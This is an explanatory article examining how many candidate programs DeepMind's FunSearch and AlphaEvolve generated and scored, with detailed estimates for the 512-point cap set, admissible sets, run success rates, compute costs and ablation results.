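# How many programs FunSearch and AlphaEvolve generated and scored for their discoveries

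## How the two systems work and what can be counted

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are two Google DeepMind systems that search for computer programs. In both, a large language model writes candidate programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each one, and the better ones go back to the model to build on. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports that FunSearch (short for "searching in the function space") found new constructions in combinatorics and new rules for packing items into bins. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that introduced the second system in May 2025, reports a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with fewer scalar multiplications, improved constructions for about a fifth of more than 50 mathematical problems, and several efficiency gains in Google's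 own computing.

Both systems need problems whose solutions a computer can grade. Finding a large set of points that avoids a forbidden pattern may be very hard, but checking that a proposed set is legal and counting its points is easy. Because the check is automatic, a bad suggestion wastes only computing time, so the systems can generate many programs and discard most of them. The number of programs is hard to determine, partly because the published figures count different things.

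### One turn of the loop in FunSearch

In the cap set problem, for example, the aim is to find as large a cap set as possible. A cap set is a set of points in an $n$-dimensional grid, with three positions along each side, in which no three points lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges).

Before the search starts, a person writes an evaluation function, which checks whether a set is legal and returns its size, and a program that builds a set. Most of that program is a fixed skeleton that the search never changes. The skeleton for cap sets calls a short function named `priority`, which gives every point in the grid a number. The skeleton then sorts the points by that number and goes down the list, adding each point that does not complete a line. Only `priority` evolves, starting from a version that returns zero for every point and so gives no guidance. Romera-Paredes and colleagues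 found that a skeleton usually improves results, because the model does not have to rewrite structure that people already know and risk breaking the program each time.

FunSearch begins each turn by picking a random island from its programs database. Islands are subpopulations of programs that evolve separately. It draws two programs from the island, favouring high scores and short code, and pastes both into a prompt, naming the lower-scoring one `priority_v0` and the higher-scoring one `priority_v1`. The prompt ends with the header of a function `priority_v2`, labelled as an improved version of the previous one, and the model writes the body. The prompt contains little else. The model was Codey, which was built on Google's PaLM 2 to write code and had no extra training on these problems. The researchers chose a fast model over a slower, better one because the method depends on generating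 many programs.

An evaluator puts the new function into the skeleton and runs the program for several values of $n$, under limits on time and memory. Each value of $n$ gives one score, and FunSearch combines the scores with an average or similar rule. It discards any program that crashes, exceeds its limits or returns an illegal set. A program that passes joins the island that supplied its prompt, and FunSearch may use it in a later prompt.

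How strongly the draw favours good programs is a matter of a formula. Within an island, FunSearch groups programs with identical scores on every input into clusters, and picks cluster $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)},$$

where $s_i$ is the cluster's score and $T$ is a temperature. The temperature falls as the island fills up and then jumps back to its starting value, so the search alternates between stricter and looser selection. Even the loose end is strict for a problem scored in whole points: at the published starting temperature of 0.1, a cluster one point ahead of another is about 22,000 times as likely to come up ($e^{10}$). Inside the chosen cluster, shorter programs have the better chance.

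FunSearch uses islands because a single population can get stuck, with most of its programs hard to improve. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

Elapsed time triggers this reset, regardless of how many programs the samplers have produced. In the pseudocode that Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in their supplement, the samplers loop forever, so the algorithm itself sets no total number of programs. Somebody decides when to stop it, and a figure such as "a million samples" reflects that decision as well as the difficulty of the problem.

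### What AlphaEvolve changes

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop as FunSearch but expands most of its parts. The user marks blocks in a code file with special comments. The system may rewrite anything inside those blocks, and the rest of the file serves as the skeleton. The evolving code can span several functions and hundreds of lines, compared with 10 to 20 lines in FunSearch. The evaluator can return several scores, so a search can optimize for more than one goal.

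In each turn, the system draws one parent program and some further programs as "inspirations". The prompt contains their code and scores, instructions on how to propose changes, and anything else the user adds, such as equations, code snippets or research papers. The model returns a diff, which lists passages to find in the parent and the text to replace them with. Applying the diff produces a child program. The evaluator runs the child, and the database stores it with its results. For very short code, the user can ask for a complete rewrite instead of a diff.

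AlphaEvolve uses two models to write programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and generates many candidates, while Gemini 2.0 Pro is slower but occasionally makes better suggestions. Samples therefore vary in price and quality, and Novikov and colleagues don't report what share comes from each model. They also describe the database only briefly. It combines ideas from island models and from MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that sorts candidates into cells by their features and keeps the best one in each cell. This lets an unusual program survive even when an ordinary one scores higher.

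Some model calls in AlphaEvolve don't produce a candidate program. In one optional step, the model writes and improves its own instructions, which evolve in a separate database. In another, a model grades qualities that are hard to score in code, such as a program's simplicity. A total of model calls would therefore include work that a total of candidate programs leaves out.

### Five quantities

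A sample is one output of the language model, meant to be one candidate program. FunSearch draws four samples from each prompt, so there are a quarter as many prompts as samples. In AlphaEvolve, a sample is usually a diff, and a diff whose search text does not match the parent program presumably yields no program to test.

A valid program is a sample that runs within its limits and returns a legal output. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write in the main text of their paper that FunSearch discards incorrect programs. In their pseudocode, however, the evaluator runs a program separately on each input and stores it if at least one input yields a score. A `priority` function that works in six dimensions but times out in eight would therefore be stored. The pseudocode also rejects any program that calls one of the older versions in its prompt, even if the program runs correctly.

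An evaluation is one execution of the scoring procedure on one candidate program. A run that fails still counts as an evaluation, and a program that hangs takes among the longest because it runs until its time limit. Evaluations within one search can differ in length because AlphaEvolve can put programs through increasingly demanding tests and drop the weak programs early.

A run is one complete search, from the starting program to the end of its budget. The FunSearch paper calls this an experiment, which can be confusing because it also likens each island within a run to a smaller experiment carried out in parallel. Chance affects every step of the search, so two runs with the same settings can end differently. For some problems the researchers made several runs and reported the best. The success rate is the share of runs that reach the reported result.

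The fifth quantity is the number of inner candidates, the mathematical objects that an evolved program tries while it runs. It hardly matters for FunSearch's cap sets, because each `priority` function leads to one finished set per dimension, so the number of objects stays roughly proportional to the number of programs. In what its users call search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that are themselves search procedures with a fixed time budget. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, who applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), explain that a single model call can then start a search through millions of constructions.

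Different ways of counting can give very different totals, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a team evolves search programs to find the largest set of points on a grid with no three in a line. The team makes five runs of 2,000 samples each. In each run, 200 samples are broken edits that never become programs. The evaluator executes the other 1,800, of which 400 crash, time out or return an invalid set. Each of the remaining 1,400 programs tries 1,000 point sets within its time limit. One of the five runs beats the record.

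| Quantity | The successful run | All five runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Samples | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Evaluations | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Valid programs | 1,400 | 7,000 |
| Inner candidates | 1,400,000 | 7,000,000 |
| Runs | 1 | 5 |

The team could truthfully report that it found the record with 1,400 working programs or by trying 1.4 million point sets, since both numbers describe the same run. Including the four failed runs would raise the total to 7 million point sets. Counting only the chain of edits from the starting code to the winning program might give a dozen.

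Researchers who build similar systems now tend to state their counting rules, but the rules differ. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) counts every evaluator call, including the starting program and any evaluation that fails or times out, so a run that generates 90 candidates counts as 91 evaluations. *ExpEvolve* (2026) counts each generated program once toward the budget, whether or not it works, but excludes model calls that propose, annotate or judge ideas without producing a program. *TurboEvolve* (2026) compares its system with OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, at equal numbers of evaluated programs. On five mathematical problems with Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenEvolve made 800 model calls and TurboEvolve made between about 153 and 243. If an OpenEvolve call produces one program, a TurboEvolve call must produce three to five. Counting calls as programs would therefore make TurboEvolve's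 search look much smaller than OpenEvolve's, although both evaluated the same number of programs.

### Millions against thousands

The best-known figures for DeepMind's two systems come from a comparison table in the AlphaEvolve white paper, reproduced below in slightly shortened form.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function | a whole code file |
| Length of evolved code | 10 to 20 lines at most | as much as hundreds of lines |
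| Language | Python | any |
| Evaluation | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | possibly hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Samples | "millions of LLM samples used" | "thousands of LLM samples suffice" |
| Models | small, with no gain from larger ones | gains from the strongest available |
| Prompt | earlier solutions only | rich context and feedback |
| Objective | one metric | several metrics at once |

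Novikov and colleagues present these entries as "capabilities and typical behaviours", not as measurements of any one result. The first sample figure is what FunSearch used, while the second is what is enough for AlphaEvolve. Dividing the first by the second therefore doesn't show how much easier a particular discovery became. Georgiev and colleagues reprinted the table six months later with the entries unchanged.

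The FunSearch entry has firmer support. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that they obtained their results with a total number of samples "on the order of 10<sup>6</sup>", although that sentence alone doesn't specify whether the total is for each run or for the whole paper. Their plots of search progress show the number of programs generated on the horizontal axis. The corresponding plots in the AlphaEvolve white paper use the percentage of the compute budget instead, so they show the shape of the curve but not the number of programs. Scientific American's launch-week report, *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, put the number of modifications per task at "hundreds or thousands", which is even less precise.

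Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, singled out this row of the table in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). He called the fall from millions of samples to thousands "a remarkable and unexpected improvement" and wrote that it would be good to understand deeply how DeepMind achieved it. He regarded most of the other rows as the ordinary progress expected between two generations of a program, and he doubted that the row about programming languages meant much.

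Better models probably account for part of the fall, but the only direct comparison in the DeepMind papers of how many calls different models need suggests that the effect is modest. On one fairly easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as runs with a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. They add that the ratio tends to grow on harder problems. Codey was older than both models, so the gap between it and Gemini may well be wider, but a twofold difference is far smaller than the thousandfold fall.

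The difference in what counts as one sample seems at least as important. A FunSearch sample is a new body for one short function, while an AlphaEvolve sample can change several components of a long program. In search mode, that program then runs a large search of its own, so part of the trial and error has moved from the language model to the evaluator, and a count of samples does not include it.

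The evaluation row of the same table suggests that a search with 0.3 per cent of the samples could need nearly as much computing for its evaluations. A million samples at FunSearch's ceiling of 20 minutes each would take about 333,000 CPU-hours. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve can use on the order of 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single new solution, and at that rate 3,000 samples would take 300,000. These totals assume that every evaluation reaches its ceiling, and the two systems ran on different hardware. Actual searches may have used far less, as FunSearch's default time limit for cap sets was 30 seconds. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of science, told the reporter of an article carried by Scientific American that AlphaEvolve was still too resource-intensive to offer freely on the company's servers.

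Davis also asked DeepMind to publish how much human time and computing went into the results and how many attempts the team made with different settings, for failures as well as successes.

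## The cap set of size 512 in eight dimensions

Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported their failed runs for one FunSearch discovery, the cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. They ran the search 140 times, and 4 runs found a set of that size, 16 points larger than the previous record. They don't state how many programs each run generated, but other figures in their paper suggest roughly a million. At that rate, the search generated about 35 million programs for each success, far more than the "couple of million" reported in the press.

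### The problem and the old record

A point in the eight-dimensional grid is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ points. Three different points lie on a line if their digits in every position are either all the same or all different. Players of the card game Set look for such triples in four dimensions, where the digits stand for number, colour, shape and shading.

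In two dimensions there are nine points, from 00 to 22. The points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, and adding any of the other five would complete a line. For instance, 22 would complete a line with 00 and 11, and 02 would complete one with 00 and 01. No cap set in two dimensions has more than four points.

The eight-dimensional grid has about 7 million lines that a cap set must avoid, according to *FunSearch* (Fawzi, 2026), a set of slides by one of the system's co-authors. Checking every possible set is infeasible because the search space has a size of around $3^{1600}$, according to Romera-Paredes and colleagues.

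Mathematicians know the maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. The largest known cap set in seven dimensions has 236 points. Two copies of it, one with 0 as the eighth digit and the other with 1, make a cap set of 472 in eight dimensions. Before FunSearch the record was 496, which came from a more complicated way of combining smaller cap sets. FunSearch reached 512 without any instructions for combining smaller sets. In dimensions three to seven it matched the best known sizes.

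### From a priority function to a cap set

In eight dimensions `priority` ranks 6,561 points, and the skeleton goes down the ranking, adding every point that doesn't complete a line. The version of the skeleton in the paper's supplement takes tied points in dictionary order.

The starting function returns zero for every point, so the skeleton considers the points in dictionary order. In two dimensions it takes 00 and 01, skips 02, takes 10 and 11, and skips the rest, which gives the four-point example above. In any number of dimensions, it takes exactly the points that contain no 2. If a point contains 2s, changing them all to 0s gives one earlier point and changing them all to 1s gives another, and the three lie on a line. The search in eight dimensions therefore starts from a cap set of $2^8 = 256$ points, half the size of the one it eventually found.

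The skeleton checks for lines as it goes, so it builds a legal set whatever numbers `priority` returns. The evaluator in the supplement only counts the points, while the version in the main text checks the set once more before counting. A poor function leads to a small set, so a sample normally fails only if its code crashes or exceeds the time or memory limit. The count also reflects partial progress, since a function that leads to 480 points scores higher than one that leads to 470, even though neither beats the record.

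`priority` has no information about which points the skeleton has already chosen. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that such simple functions work so well. They also tried programs that could use the partly built set in a more sophisticated way, but got no better results.

The function that produced the 512 points has 32 lines below its header, more than the "10 to 20 lines" that DeepMind's later comparison table gives as FunSearch's maximum. It raises or lowers a point's number depending on where the point has zeros and whether certain pairs of digits match, such as the second and the last. The researchers studied the function and the set together and worked out an explicit description that divides the 512 points into four groups of 128. One group is half of the 256 points that contain no zero.

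The prompt gave the model very little information about the problem. The skeleton opens with the description "Finds large cap sets", and the published rules for building a prompt appear to keep that line. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations for a genetic algorithm*, therefore slightly overstates the case in arguing that the model never learns what problem it is working on. But the prompt leaves out the greedy procedure, so the model can't infer from it why one function beats another. Much of the guidance has to come from selection, which is one reason to expect a large number of samples.

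### How long a million programs can take

The supplement gives these default settings for cap sets:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---:|
| Samplers | 15 |
| Samples per prompt | 4 |
| Earlier programs in each prompt | 2 |
| Evaluators | 140 |
| Time limit for an evaluation | 30 seconds |
| Memory limit | 2 GB |
| Islands | 10 |
| Time between island resets | 4 hours |

Evaluating a million programs would take at most 30 million seconds of processor time, if each ran until the 30-second limit. Spread over 140 evaluators, that is about 214,000 seconds, or 60 hours. With the 150 evaluators that the paper's main text mentions as typical, it would be about 56 hours.

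Real evaluations probably took much less than 30 seconds. A working program calls a short function 6,561 times and then builds a set of a few hundred points, which should be quick on a modern processor unless the function is very slow. However, the published code runs a program separately for each dimension. If the team scored every program in several dimensions, with a new 30-second limit each time, the ceiling would be several times higher.

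The language model could also have been the bottleneck. To produce a million samples in 60 hours, each of the 15 samplers would need four new programs from the model about every 13 seconds. If the model was slower, a run would take longer than 60 hours however fast the evaluators were.

### Why the figure is probably per run

Romera-Paredes and colleagues give a total of about a million samples. If that total is for one run rather than the whole paper, the 140 runs together would have used about 140 million.

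The supplement makes the whole-paper reading very hard to defend. Its plots for a related problem, admissible sets, show individual runs up to 2.5 million programs, so one such run would use up the total. Davis reports that Pawan Kumar, a FunSearch co-author, told him by email that the best run on that problem reached the optimum after 1,732,100 calls to the model.

The default settings also suggest that the 140 cap set runs did not share a million samples. If they had, each run would have had about 7,000, which the evaluators could get through in 26 minutes even if every program timed out. Unless the model was extremely slow, the runs would have ended long before the first island reset at four hours, so the resets would have served no purpose.

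A million samples per run is therefore a reasonable but rough estimate. "On the order of" a million could mean anything from about 300,000 to 3 million, and the exact numbers come from admissible sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues don't separately state the budget of the 140 cap set runs or say whether all of them had the same one.

### Counting the failed runs

Four of the 140 runs succeeded, or one in 35. At a million samples per run, that is about 35 million samples per success and about 140 million across all the runs.

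Four successes are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from 1.1 to 7.1 per cent, so a success could take anywhere from 14 to 90 runs on average. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method raises the upper limit to 128 runs. The next table combines this uncertainty with the uncertainty about the size of a run.

| Assumed samples per run | One success, at 35 runs | One success, at 14 to 90 runs | All 140 runs |
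|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500,000 | 17.5 million | 7 to 45 million | 70 million |
| 1 million | 35 million | 14 to 90 million | 140 million |
| 2.5 million | 87.5 million | 35 to 225 million | 350 million |

Thirty-five runs is an average, so a team starting from scratch could need fewer or more. If the true rate is one in 35, the team would have an even chance of finding the set within 24 runs but would need 104 runs for a 95 per cent chance. The runs don't depend on each other, so a team with enough machines could do them all at once and finish in a few days, though it would still have to pay for every run.

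Romera-Paredes and colleagues don't report when the set appeared in each of the four successful runs. Samples drawn after that point played no part in the discovery, but excluding only those samples would barely change the total, because 34 of every 35 samples went into runs that failed. If the set appeared early in all four successful runs, however, the team could have stopped the other runs early too and made the same discovery with far fewer samples.

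The 140 runs may also not be the whole search. The experiments with more sophisticated programs needed separate runs, as did a variant of FunSearch that puts only one earlier program in the prompt. The team also tried this variant on eight-dimensional cap sets and found it less successful. It presumably did test runs while developing the system, too. It isn't clear whether the run that first found the 512 points is one of the 140 or came before them. In his review, Davis asked more broadly which other mathematical problems the team tried and to what extent it selected the ones that worked.

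### What the press and later papers reported

In December 2023, MIT Technology Review wrote that FunSearch had needed "a couple of million suggestions" and "a few dozen repetitions of the overall process" (quoted in Willison 2023). The passage doesn't make clear what counts as a repetition. If it is a complete run, "a few dozen" agrees well with 35 runs per success, and each run would have produced a couple of million suggestions. A repetition could also be an island reset, since a search of three or four days has about 20 of them. It can't be a single turn of the loop, because a few dozen prompts with four samples each would produce fewer than about 200 programs.

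The news site The Decoder wrote of "a few days and millions of suggestions" without mentioning the repeated runs. This omission makes it seem that a few million samples are enough to find the set. Two runs of a million samples each would together have had about a 6 per cent chance of finding it.

Academic papers have repeated a similar number. *QUBE* (2024), which presents a later method for evolving programs with a language model, reports that FunSearch used approximately 2.5 million samples. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), a philosophical paper, states that the results required about 2.5 million iterations. The number probably comes from the plots for admissible sets, whose horizontal axis ends at 2.5 million. That is how far the researchers plotted those runs, not how many samples any result needed, and the plots don't show the cap set search.

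A count for the winning run measures how much work went into the program in that population. It doesn't measure the search that led to the discovery, because nobody knew in advance which run would win. A count for that search would be about the same if nearly every run succeeded, but for this result the two differ by a factor of about 35.

### A cheaper reimplementation

*Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative later test on the same problem. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who works on cap sets, also co-wrote the original FunSearch paper. His group wrote a version of FunSearch that mathematicians can run on ordinary computers with commercial language models. They tested seven models on eight-dimensional cap sets, with eight runs each, and still listed 512 as the best known size.

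None of the 56 runs reached 512, or even the old record of 496. The best result was 448, reached by two runs with Codestral Mamba and one with Mistral Tiny. That is less than the 472 points from two copies of the best seven-dimensional set. Those models cost less than a dollar per run, while GPT-4o cost $20 per run and got no further than 397.

Ellenberg and colleagues don't report the number of samples. They gave each run 2 million "relative tokens", a combined count of the text a model reads and writes, weighted by price. If a sample uses 200 to 1,000 relative tokens, a guess based on the usual length of these functions, each run would have produced 2,000 to 10,000 samples. All 56 runs together would have produced 112,000 to 560,000, fewer than a single DeepMind run of a million samples.

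The small budget may not fully explain these results, because the group's longer runs did no better. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 times as many tokens in each of two runs, with islands resetting every 15 minutes in one and every hour in the other. These runs reached 370 and 349, while the best of the same model's eight short runs had reached 379. The eight short runs cost $4 in total, and each long run cost $25. Ellenberg and colleagues conclude that many short searches are a better use of money than one long search.

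The cap set evidence for this is weak. Comparing the best of eight short runs with a single long run favours the short runs. The average short run reached 348, so both long runs did slightly better than a typical short one. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had the lowest average of the seven models on this problem, and a better model might have gained more from the extra tokens. Still, a fiftyfold increase in budget brought at most 22 more points than an average short run, which was more than 160 points short of the record.

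If DeepMind's runs levelled off in the same way, running them longer would have done little to improve the odds of reaching 512, and starting again would have been better. Confirming this would require the progress curves from the 140 runs. The 56 short runs also don't show that restarts alone would be enough, since none of them came within 60 points of the record.

Ellenberg and colleagues also warn that any model trained after the FunSearch paper came out may have seen the record-breaking program. Such a model could reproduce the program from memory, which would make its sample count a poor measure of how hard the set is to find. No run in their tests reached 512, so there is no sign that this happened. But if a future run finds the set after a few thousand samples, researchers would need to check for memorization before comparing that count with DeepMind's 35 million.

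## Admissible sets: a published program count, its cost and its ablations

The number of programs per run for the 512-point cap set is an estimate from indirect evidence, but FunSearch's other main result on cap sets has a published count. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that finding the full-size admissible set I(15,10) required about two million programs, and they estimate the price and energy use of a search that size. Two of five runs found the set, so one success took about five million programs on average. They also tested FunSearch on this problem with parts removed or replaced, which gives some evidence of how much the number of programs contributed.

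### How admissible sets produce large cap sets

Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest cap set grows as the number of dimensions rises. Joining the points of the 112-point cap set in six dimensions end to end in pairs gives a cap set of 112² points in 12 dimensions. Each further six dimensions multiply the size by 112, or by $112^{1/6} \approx 2.1955$ per dimension, which is a lower bound on the growth rate. Any cap set gives a lower bound in the same way. The record 512-point cap set in eight dimensions gives only $512^{1/8} \approx 2.1810$, so it did not improve the lower bound. The best upper bound is about 2.755.

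An admissible set is a list of words made of the digits 0, 1 and 2, each giving a different way to join small cap sets. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) starts from three cap sets in six dimensions: $A_0$ with 12 points, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ with 112 points each. The word 022 means that a point from $A_0$, a point from $A_2$ and another point from $A_2$ are joined in that order into a single point with 18 digits.

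Using many words at once can create lines between points that come from different words. The three small cap sets help prevent this, because three blocks can neither coincide nor lie on a line if they come from $A_0$, $A_0$ and $A_1$, from $A_0$, $A_0$ and $A_2$, or from $A_0$, $A_1$ and $A_2$. Three words therefore produce no line with one point from each if at some position their digits are 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2 or 0, 1, 2, in any order. The words 022, 102 and 110 meet this condition, since their middle digits are 2, 0 and 1. All the words must also have the same number of nonzero digits, and no two words may have them in exactly the same positions. This rules out lines with two points from one word and one from another.

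I(n,w) stands for an admissible set of n-digit words, each with w nonzero digits, that has one word for every choice of the w nonzero positions. It has $\binom{n}{w}$ words, the most these rules allow. A(n,w) stands for admissible sets that may be incomplete.

Zeros are expensive, because $A_0$ has 12 points instead of 112. The three words above give 3 × 12 × 112² = 451,584 points, fewer than the 1.4 million from simple joining. A useful admissible set needs enough words to outweigh its zeros. Tyrrell also softens the penalty by first combining k copies of the small cap sets into bigger building blocks. His formula for the size of the result leads to a lower bound on the growth rate $C$,

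$$C \ge 112^{1/6}\left(|S|\left(\frac{3k}{28}\right)^{n-w}\right)^{1/(6kn)},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of words. His I(11,7) has 330 words and gives 2.21798 with k = 6. A further refinement brought the record to 2.21802, which stood when DeepMind began publishing on the problem.

Pebody later proved, in *Admissible sets do not exist for all parameters* (2024), that for some n and w no full-size set exists, so a search for a new one may be bound to fail. But an incomplete set still gives a bound, and it can beat the old record without being close to full size. By the formula, about 2,230 of the 3,003 words in a full I(15,10) are enough.

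### The symmetry that people found

The skeleton for admissible sets works like the one for cap sets, except that `priority` ranks words instead of points. For I(12,7) there are 101,376 candidate words, and an admissible set can contain at most 792 of them. Three of five runs found a set of that size, which raised the bound to 2.2184.

To understand what the successful program was doing, the researchers read its code and ran FunSearch again from that program with a different score. The new score subtracted a millionth of a point for each word that the skeleton left out even though the function ranked it above some word in the finished set. This favored functions whose rankings described the set more closely, because the researchers expected them to be easier to interpret. The search produced a longer function in which the pattern was easier to see.

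In that function, every test compares digits within one of four groups of three: positions 0, 4 and 8, positions 1, 5 and 9, and so on. Rotating the three digits within a group leaves the word's priority unchanged. This did not guarantee that the set had the same symmetry, because the skeleton skips some high-ranking words, but the researchers checked and found that rotating the digits in any group left the set of 792 words unchanged. They called such sets symmetric and guessed that larger ones existed.

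They then rewrote the skeleton so that it could build only symmetric sets. The new version cuts each word into groups of three digits and describes each group by one of seven patterns, such as 001 or 012. A pattern also covers its own rotations, so one choice can add as many as 243 words to I(15,10). Counting candidates from the two published skeletons shows how much this shrank the search:

| Target | Candidates without symmetry | Candidates with symmetry |
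|---|---:|---:|
| I(15,10) | 3,075,072 | 2,432 |
| A(24,17) | about 45 billion | 435,712 |

The original skeleton could not have run for A(24,17), because it begins by listing every 24-digit word, about 282 billion of them, and the memory limit for these problems was 5 GB. For I(15,10), it would have needed about three million calls to `priority` for each program, which could use much of the 120-second time limit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues list I(15,10) as out of reach for FunSearch without the symmetry, though they don't say how many runs they tried.

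According to a first-person account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), much larger sets followed quickly once the search covered only symmetric ones. The published count of two million programs comes from this later stage. It excludes the five runs on I(12,7) and the extra search for a readable program, neither of which has a published count. It also excludes the time people took to read code. A team that started with the general skeleton and never noticed the symmetry could have generated far more than two million programs for I(15,10) and found nothing.

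All three full-size I(12,7) sets that FunSearch found in its five runs were symmetric, although fewer than 1 per cent of all such sets are. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the search favours short programs and the model tends to write code that resembles human code. A short loop that handles every group of digits in the same way tends to produce a symmetric set. The symmetry would have been much harder to notice if the solver had returned only a list of 792 words.

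### The three results

| Admissible set | Words found | Full size | Bound on growth rate | Runs that reached it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| I(12,7) | 792 | 792 | 2.2184 | 3 of 5 |
| I(15,10) | 3,003 | 3,003 | 2.2194 | 2 of 5 |
| A(24,17) | 237,984 | 346,104 | 2.2202 | no rate given in the text |

The formula above reproduces all three bounds, with k set to 7, 5 and 4. FunSearch made five runs on each set, and all 15 beat the earlier record of 2.2180. Only 4 of 140 runs succeeded on the eight-dimensional cap set, but the two success rates are not directly comparable. A run on the cap set had to find a set of more than 496 points, while a run on A(24,17) could beat the record with an incomplete set.

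The small gain from 2.2180 to 2.2202 compounds with each dimension. In 1,000 dimensions, the higher rate gives a cap set about 2.7 times as large.

The bound is no longer the record. In *X-evolve*, Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) raised it to 2.2203 with a set in A(27,19). In *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, Lu (2026) reports that Eric Naslund later announced 2.22175, and claims a bound above 2.2292 from a different construction.

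Zhai and colleagues also claim that their method needs up to 100 times fewer model calls than earlier methods. Their model writes programs with adjustable parts, and an ordinary search then tries different settings without calling the model again. The program behind their A(27,19) set has about $10^{15}$ possible settings. They also searched for symmetric sets from the start, and their prompts for the cap set problem direct the model towards symmetrical relations between digits. Their lower count therefore benefits from an insight about symmetry that the DeepMind researchers had to find first.

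### What two million programs cost

Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the equipment that someone would need to repeat the I(15,10) experiment. The language model is StarCoder, an open-source code model with 15 billion parameters. Fifteen copies run on one Nvidia A100 GPU each, while five servers run 32 evaluators each, for two days. They put the price on Google Cloud at $800 to $1,400 and the energy at 250 to 500 kWh, about 0.5 per cent of what it took to train StarCoder. Dividing by two million gives the cost of a single program:

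| Resource | Whole run | Per program |
|---|---:|---:|
| Elapsed time | 2 days | 0.09 seconds |
| GPU time | 720 hours | 1.3 seconds |
| Evaluator time | 7,680 hours | at most 13.8 seconds |
| Price | $800 to $1,400 | 0.04 to 0.07 cents |
| Energy | 250 to 500 kWh | 0.13 to 0.25 Wh |

The whole system processes about 11.6 programs a second. Evaluators spent at most about a ninth of the 120-second limit on each program on average, and may have spent less if some sat idle waiting for the model, so most programs must have finished or crashed early. If every program had run to the limit, the 160 evaluators would have needed 17 days. A single evaluator averaging a ninth of the limit per program would need about 320 days, which is why the researchers call parallel computing essential to the result.

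These prices are for generating two million programs, which may not produce an I(15,10). None of the five StarCoder runs found the full set. The two successful runs used Codey, DeepMind's default model for FunSearch, and their cost is unpublished.

At two successes in five, a team would need an average of 2.5 runs, or five million programs, per success. These would cost $2,000 to $3,500 and use 625 to 1,250 kWh if Codey's running cost and energy use are similar to StarCoder's. The total could be nearer six million programs, since the plots follow runs as far as 2.5 million and a failed run has no natural stopping point. The success rate is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson's method) of 12 to 77 per cent, so the average could be from 2.6 million to 17 million programs per success.

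Finding the 512-point cap set took about 35 million programs per success, which would cost $14,000 to $24,500 at the same price per program. This estimate is rough because cap set programs take a different amount of time to evaluate than admissible set programs. *QUBE* reports that most other methods that pair a language model with evolution use fewer than 10,000 samples, and 10,000 samples would cost $4 to $7 at this rate.

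### Removing parts of FunSearch

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much worse it performs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did their ablations on the symmetric I(15,10) problem, running each version five times with different random seeds. They also ran two other comparisons on this problem, one with a different language model and one without a language model.

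| Version | Change | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|---:|
| Standard FunSearch | none | 2 of 5 |
| One program per prompt | the model sees one earlier program instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| Single island | all programs share one population | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | every sample comes from the starting prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | the model writes code that outputs the whole ranking | 0 of 5 |
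| StarCoder | a different language model | 0 of 5 |
| Random mutations | no language model | 0 of 5 |

The success counts alone aren't enough to tell which of these versions is better. If standard FunSearch and a version with no successes were equally good, there would still be a 22 per cent chance that both successes came from standard FunSearch. The average size of the largest set found so far is more informative because it also includes the runs that failed. Standard FunSearch had the highest average of the five versions in the ablation, and the researchers single out the skeleton and evolution as particularly important.

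The version without evolution is a best-of-N search, which tests whether drawing many samples is enough. The model receives the same prompt every time, and the researchers keep the best program. With the same number of samples as standard FunSearch, it did much worse, so feeding good programs back into the prompt clearly helped. However, the test puts best-of-N at a disadvantage because the starting prompt contains only a function that returns zero for every word, which gives the model no useful example. Drawing two million samples from a prompt with a moderately good program would show more precisely how much repeated feedback adds. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), which presents a later system of this kind, also reports that choosing programs to modify partly by their score worked better than random search.

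In the version without a skeleton, the model had to write code that outputs an ordered list of all the candidate words, but a fixed procedure still went down that list and left out any word that broke the rules. The test therefore shows the value of asking for a short function that rates one word at a time, but not what would happen if the model had to solve the whole problem itself. Later evidence suggests that the starting code also matters. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) reports that the choice of initial program had a clear effect in experiments that used FunSearch to find hard examples for bin-packing rules, with 30 trials per setting.

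The single-island runs found large sets but never the full one. Using a single island also removed the four-hourly resets, which need at least one other island to copy from. The result therefore can't show whether the runs fell short because they lacked separate populations or because they lacked regular resets.

There is little evidence that putting two earlier programs in the prompt helps on this problem. Standard FunSearch succeeded twice and the ablated version once, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although standard FunSearch also had the higher average. None of the ablations removes the symmetry, so they can't be used to compare its contribution with that of the islands or the prompt.

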